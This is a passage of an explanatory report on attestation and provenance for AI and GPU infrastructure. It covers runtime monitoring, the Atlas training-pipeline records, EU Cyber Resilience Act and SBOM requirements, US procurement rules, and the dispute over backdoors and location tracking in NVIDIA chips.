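1. At launch, code that the processor has measured checks the file system, which includes the monitoring software.
2. An enforcer applies approved settings. It also uses eBPF, a way to run small programs inside the Linux kernel, to stop other programs from altering the evidence.
3. A recorder logs the events that each customer wants to know about, such as changes to files or settings.
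4. When a customer sends a nonce, a reporter signs the records for that customer's work. The processor's attestation report vouches for the reporter's key.

Customers who share a machine see evidence only about their own work.

The researchers first used the system to monitor software builds. It recorded the address of each source repository and the exact version the build fetched. These records could have helped in LiteLLM's October attack, in which the release process fetched code from a lookalike repository. The recorder is separate from the build's instructions, so an attacker who changed those instructions could not simply write the genuine repository's name in the record.

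The slowdown depended heavily on how much the system recorded. Linux's existing tool for hashing every file that programs use slowed Linux kernel builds by about 5% when one build ran alone and by 62% when 64 ran at once. Recording only the repositories added a negligible delay.

In the second test, the system monitored settings that changed after launch. It took about 12 milliseconds to produce a signed report on 12 files, a security policy and the related log entries, so a customer could request new evidence often. Checking a 2.6-gigabyte file system at launch took 2.6 seconds. However, the researchers left machine learning workloads for future work.

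The recorder's main weakness is that it depends on the kernel it monitors. An attacker who took over the kernel after launch could probably hide later events. The researchers used an AMD EPYC 7313, one of the Milan processors whose attestation Shen and Qin later broke, so a real deployment would need newer hardware. Galanou and colleagues expect the design to work with equivalent technology from Intel and Arm.

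### Atlas and the history of a model

A hash of a model's weights identifies the model but doesn't show how it was trained. Atlas, a prototype from Intel's research laboratory, records that history by hashing everything that enters and leaves each stage, from preparing the data to deploying the model (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025). Each stage runs in a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX, which signs a record of what happened. The record also contains the hash of the previous stage's record.

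Suppose a company cleans a dataset in stage 1 and trains a model on it in stage 2. If someone swaps the dataset between the stages, the hash of the training data will not match the output listed in record 1. If they later change record 1 to hide the swap, its hash will no longer match the one stored in record 2. Atlas keeps the records in a transparency log based on Sigstore's software, so a customer can trace a model back through its stages without seeing the private training data.

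Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas on two fine-tuning jobs, which adapt an existing model to a new task. One used BERT, an older language model, and the other used models that rank search results. Recording added less than 8% to training time, and storing earlier results cut verification time by up to half. The researchers call these performance tests preliminary.

The prototype attests work done on the CPU but not on the GPU, where most training of large models happens. NVIDIA's confidential mode could fill that gap, but it would slow training further. Atlas can also verify only that the company used a given dataset, not whether the dataset was already poisoned when it entered the first stage.

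### Customers who never read the code

Most people who use these services will never read the source code or rebuild an image, but they can still benefit when others do, because their device or SDK accepts only publicly listed software. An operator who wanted to spy on one customer would have to list the malicious release where every researcher could find it.

Suppose 20 outsiders examine a release, and each has a 10% chance of noticing a backdoor. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one notices is:

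1 − 0.9^20 = 88%

The real figure could be much lower, because reviewers often use the same tools and miss the same things. If nobody examines the release, the probability is zero, even if the code is open. Rewards like Apple's give researchers a reason to look, and some companies pay for reviews. For example, zkSecurity audited dstack, the software behind the two applications that TEE.fail deceived. zkSecurity examined whether dstack's builds were reproducible and whether its measurements recorded the right events.

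Researchers may also find a backdoor too late to protect a release's first users. If they take three weeks, the operator has had three weeks of prompts. The public log would help establish which release was malicious and when it appeared, but it could not recover the data. As with new packages, customers with sensitive prompts would do better to wait until outsiders have had time to examine a release. Tinfoil's release pinning could eventually let them do this, if it also covers the model servers.

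## What governments require of suppliers

Apple and Tinfoil chose to let outsiders check their software. Most makers of firmware, drivers and hypervisors disclose much less, and few customers have the bargaining power to demand more. Governments can require disclosure from every company that sells a product, or only from those that sell it to the government.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the European Union. It came into force on 10 December 2024, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*. Under the text adopted that year, makers have to report exploited flaws from 11 September 2026 and meet the remaining requirements from 11 December 2027.

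The Act sorts products by their main function. Springlex's *Annex III Important products with digital elements* reproduces the lists of "important" products, which fall into two classes.

| Product | Class | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisors, container runtimes, tamper-resistant processors | Important, Class II | An outside body |
| Operating systems, boot managers, network interfaces | Important, Class I | The maker, if it follows recognised standards; otherwise an outside body |
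| GPU drivers sold separately | Not listed | The maker |
| Other device firmware | Usually that of the device | As for the device |

CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* lists three routes to compliance for Class II products. An outside body can examine the product's design, and the maker then ensures that each copy matches it. Alternatively, the outside body can approve the maker's whole quality system. The third route is for the maker to obtain a European security certificate at the "substantial" level or above.

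The European Commission published technical descriptions of the classes in November 2025, but some products will still be hard to classify. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, for example, works alongside a container runtime and may or may not count as one.

A product's class affects who checks it, but the basic requirements are the same for all products. Makers must ship products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, and must provide security updates, normally for at least five years. NVIDIA's monitoring exporter, whose default settings let outsiders crash it, would have been hard to reconcile with the rule on secure defaults.

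A maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These deadlines do not apply to a flaw that researchers find but nobody exploits. The maker must also inform affected users. The user of a cloud hypervisor is the cloud provider, so tenants depend on the provider to pass the warning on.

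Cloud services mostly come under the NIS2 Directive, which requires medium-sized and large cloud providers to manage security risks, including those from suppliers, and to report significant incidents. The Cyber Resilience Act covers an online service only if a product's maker is responsible for the service and the product needs it to perform one of its functions.

Under this division, an outside body will have to assess Broadcom's VMware hypervisor because Broadcom sells it. A provider that writes a hypervisor only for its own data centres, and sells only virtual machines, does not put the hypervisor on the market. NIS2 probably applies instead, with no outside assessment of the hypervisor as a product.

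### A bill of materials for a GPU container

The Cyber Resilience Act also requires makers to draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Each entry normally lists a component's name, version and supplier, and which other components depend on it. Makers do not have to publish the SBOM, but authorities can demand it.

Suppose the company in the opening example rebuilt its container during the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM. A much shortened SBOM, with an invented package called agent-tools, might contain these entries:

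| Component | Version | Needed by |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 24.04 | The container |
| vLLM | 0.17.0 | The container |
| PyTorch | 2.10.0 | vLLM |
| CUDA libraries | 12.8 | PyTorch |
| agent-tools | 3.1 | The container |
| LiteLLM | 1.82.7 | agent-tools |

When LiteLLM's maintainers announce that version 1.82.7 is malicious, the company can search the SBOMs of all its containers in seconds and find this one, even though its engineers never chose to install LiteLLM. But the Act only requires an SBOM to cover top-level dependencies, the components that a product uses directly. An SBOM that met only this minimum could list agent-tools and omit LiteLLM.

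Even a complete SBOM for the container would miss many of the flaws that affect a GPU server:

| Problem | Does the container's SBOM help? |
|---|---|
| Container Toolkit flaw of 2025 | No, because the Toolkit runs on the host |
| GPU driver flaws of May 2026 | No, because the host supplies the driver |
| MegaRAC login flaw | No, because the firmware is in the BMC |
| Contaminated build of a listed package | Only after someone has identified the bad version |

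An SBOM doesn't record how each component was built, which is the purpose of build provenance. It can also be wrong, because a tool that reads only package records may miss a library copied into another package, and an attacker who controls the build can leave a component out. A match between a listed component and a known vulnerability can be a false alarm if the program never uses the flawed part.

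### US federal purchasing

The United States has used its purchasing power instead of a general product law. A 2022 memorandum required federal agencies to obtain a statement from each software supplier that it followed certain secure development practices. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* traces the standard form for these statements to the SolarWinds attack and others like it. The government called the statement an attestation, but it was a company's promise about its own conduct, and a buyer could not check it the way a key server checks a processor's signed report.

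Vought (2026) rescinded the attestation requirement on 23 January 2026 in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, a memorandum from the White House budget office. He criticized the requirement for imposing "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and neglecting insecure hardware. Lipner, who heads the industry group SAFECode, disagreed about the burden in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*. SAFECode's main complaint was that the attestation form covered only some of the practices in the government's framework.

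Agencies must still keep complete inventories of their software and hardware and write their own policies for assessing both. They can choose among several kinds of evidence:

- The old form is still available, but no longer compulsory.
- A contract can require the supplier to provide a current SBOM on request.
- For a cloud platform, Vought advises agencies to specify an SBOM of the "runtime production environment".
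- A federal framework from 2023 describes a hardware bill of materials, which lists physical parts.

Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts more uncertainty for suppliers, because each agency can now ask for something different. The advice on cloud platforms is still an improvement for customers who want to know about the host. An SBOM of the running system could list the hypervisor, the Virtual GPU Manager and the Container Toolkit, which the container's own SBOM leaves out. The memorandum does not specify whether this SBOM must include firmware, so a contract should name the BMC and DPU. A private company could ask for the same terms, although a small customer may not get them.

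### China's questions about the H20

The hardware complaint in the memorandum is harder to address with a list of parts, because a genuine part can contain a function its maker has not disclosed. China raised this possibility about the H20, a GPU that NVIDIA designed to comply with US limits on exports to China.

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US government allowed H20 sales to resume, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA. The regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the statement, in which the regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips and claimed that unnamed American experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown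 technology was mature. The regulator gave no technical evidence that the H20 contained either. It told NVIDIA to explain the risks and submit supporting documents.

A summons is not normally a penalty in Chinese law. A formal security review is more serious. The memory maker Micron failed such a review in 2023, less than two months after it began, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to stop using its products. The regulator had not opened a security review of NVIDIA at the time of the summons.

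NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors or gave anyone remote control. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argued that a hidden control would help hackers. It cited the Clipper Chip, a US encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government a way to decrypt messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in that chip. NVIDIA contrasted hidden controls with optional software that customers know about and agree to use.

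Two weeks after the summons, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work. The regulator does not appear to have published a finding since. The question now matters less commercially because NVIDIA's sales to Chinese data centres had fallen almost to zero by August 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

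### American proposals for location checks

Congressmen Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of these chips to China in 2024 and 2025.

The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in exported chips, and a draft from July 2025 extended this to a year. A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. On 3 December 2026 it received the last approval it needed for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that exported chips would need either location tracking or a way to monitor inventories. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed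 one every year for half a century.

Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that inspections and sworn statements would count as verification. Signals from the chip are harder to evade than either. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes a method based on signal delays, like the network test by Alpay and Alpay. The method would be stronger if the GPU also had to include a fresh nonce in each reply and sign the reply with its built-in key.

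Suppose an exporter registers a GPU in Singapore and smugglers move it to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. A signal needs at least 38 milliseconds for the round trip, so the GPU cannot reply to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds. A proxy near the server cannot reply in its place because it lacks the GPU's signing key. The measured delay also includes the time the GPU takes to sign, and every unexplained millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. A slow reply doesn't prove that anyone moved the chip, because the network might be congested.

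In March 2026 an industry association that includes NVIDIA called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Foster later said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could comply. NVIDIA has not confirmed this. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets operators verify the identity and location of their GPUs for US government audits. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, so the claim that location checks are unworkable is no longer convincing.

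Fleet Intelligence collects temperature, power use, configuration and network delays, and signs the readings with a certificate built into each GPU, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026). The signature identifies the GPU but doesn't prove that the readings are accurate. If software on the host measured the network delay, a dishonest operator might change the number before the GPU signed it. A smuggler could also disconnect the GPU, although the missing readings might prompt an inspection.

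Tenants of these neoclouds will have one more piece of software beneath their jobs that sends data to NVIDIA. It is not a secret backdoor, since it is open source and outsiders can examine it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). However, the software was optional when NVIDIA defended it in 2025, and for these providers it no longer is. The Chinese regulator was also partly right about tracking, because a GPU that has a secret key and a network connection can be tracked without a hidden circuit.

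The Chip Security Act would not let anyone remotely disable a diverted chip. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. The licence issuer could then disable a chip by withholding its licence, which is close to the kill switch that NVIDIA opposes.

### Why no certificate can rule out a hidden function

The public evidence for a backdoor in NVIDIA's H20 is very weak. China could prove its suspicion by finding a shutdown circuit in one chip, but NVIDIA has no equivalent way to disprove it. No signature can rule out a backdoor, because a valid device certificate shows that NVIDIA made the chip, and NVIDIA is the company under suspicion.

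Ordinary testing can't do so either. Suppose a circuit turns the chip off when it receives one particular 128-bit number. A laboratory that tried a billion numbers a second for 100 years would have about one chance in 100 billion billion of finding it. Until the chip received that number, it would pass every test of speed and accuracy.

Design review is more promising, because an engineer who reads the circuit's design can notice a suspicious comparison without guessing the number. But the maker has to hand over the complete design, and a reviewer can overlook a function disguised as a debugging feature. Someone also has to show that the factory built the circuit according to the reviewed design, as with Caliptra's published design.

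A laboratory can check this by removing a chip's layers one at a time, photographing the circuits and comparing them with the design. This destroys the chip, so it works only on samples. If a maker had altered 1% of its chips, a random sample of 10 would include an altered one with a probability of:

1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%

A sample of 300 would raise the probability to 95% but cost much more. The laboratory should buy its samples anonymously, since a dishonest maker would submit clean ones. It should also be independent, because Beijing would have little reason to accept a report from a laboratory that NVIDIA or the US government had chosen.

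Assessments under the Cyber Resilience Act have the same limit. An outside body checks a hypervisor against a set of requirements and may find careless design or an undocumented account, but its approval does not rule out behavior that the check missed.

An operator can reduce the danger without knowing whether the function exists. If a firewall blocks all unexpected traffic to and from a GPU server, a shutdown command sent over the internet will not reach the server, and stolen data will be harder to send out. A command hidden in a driver update or a customer's query could still get through. Ten days before the summons, China's security ministry recommended monitoring for abnormal traffic and suggested domestic chips for the most sensitive posts. A domestic chip can also contain a hidden function, but its maker is under the Chinese government's authority.
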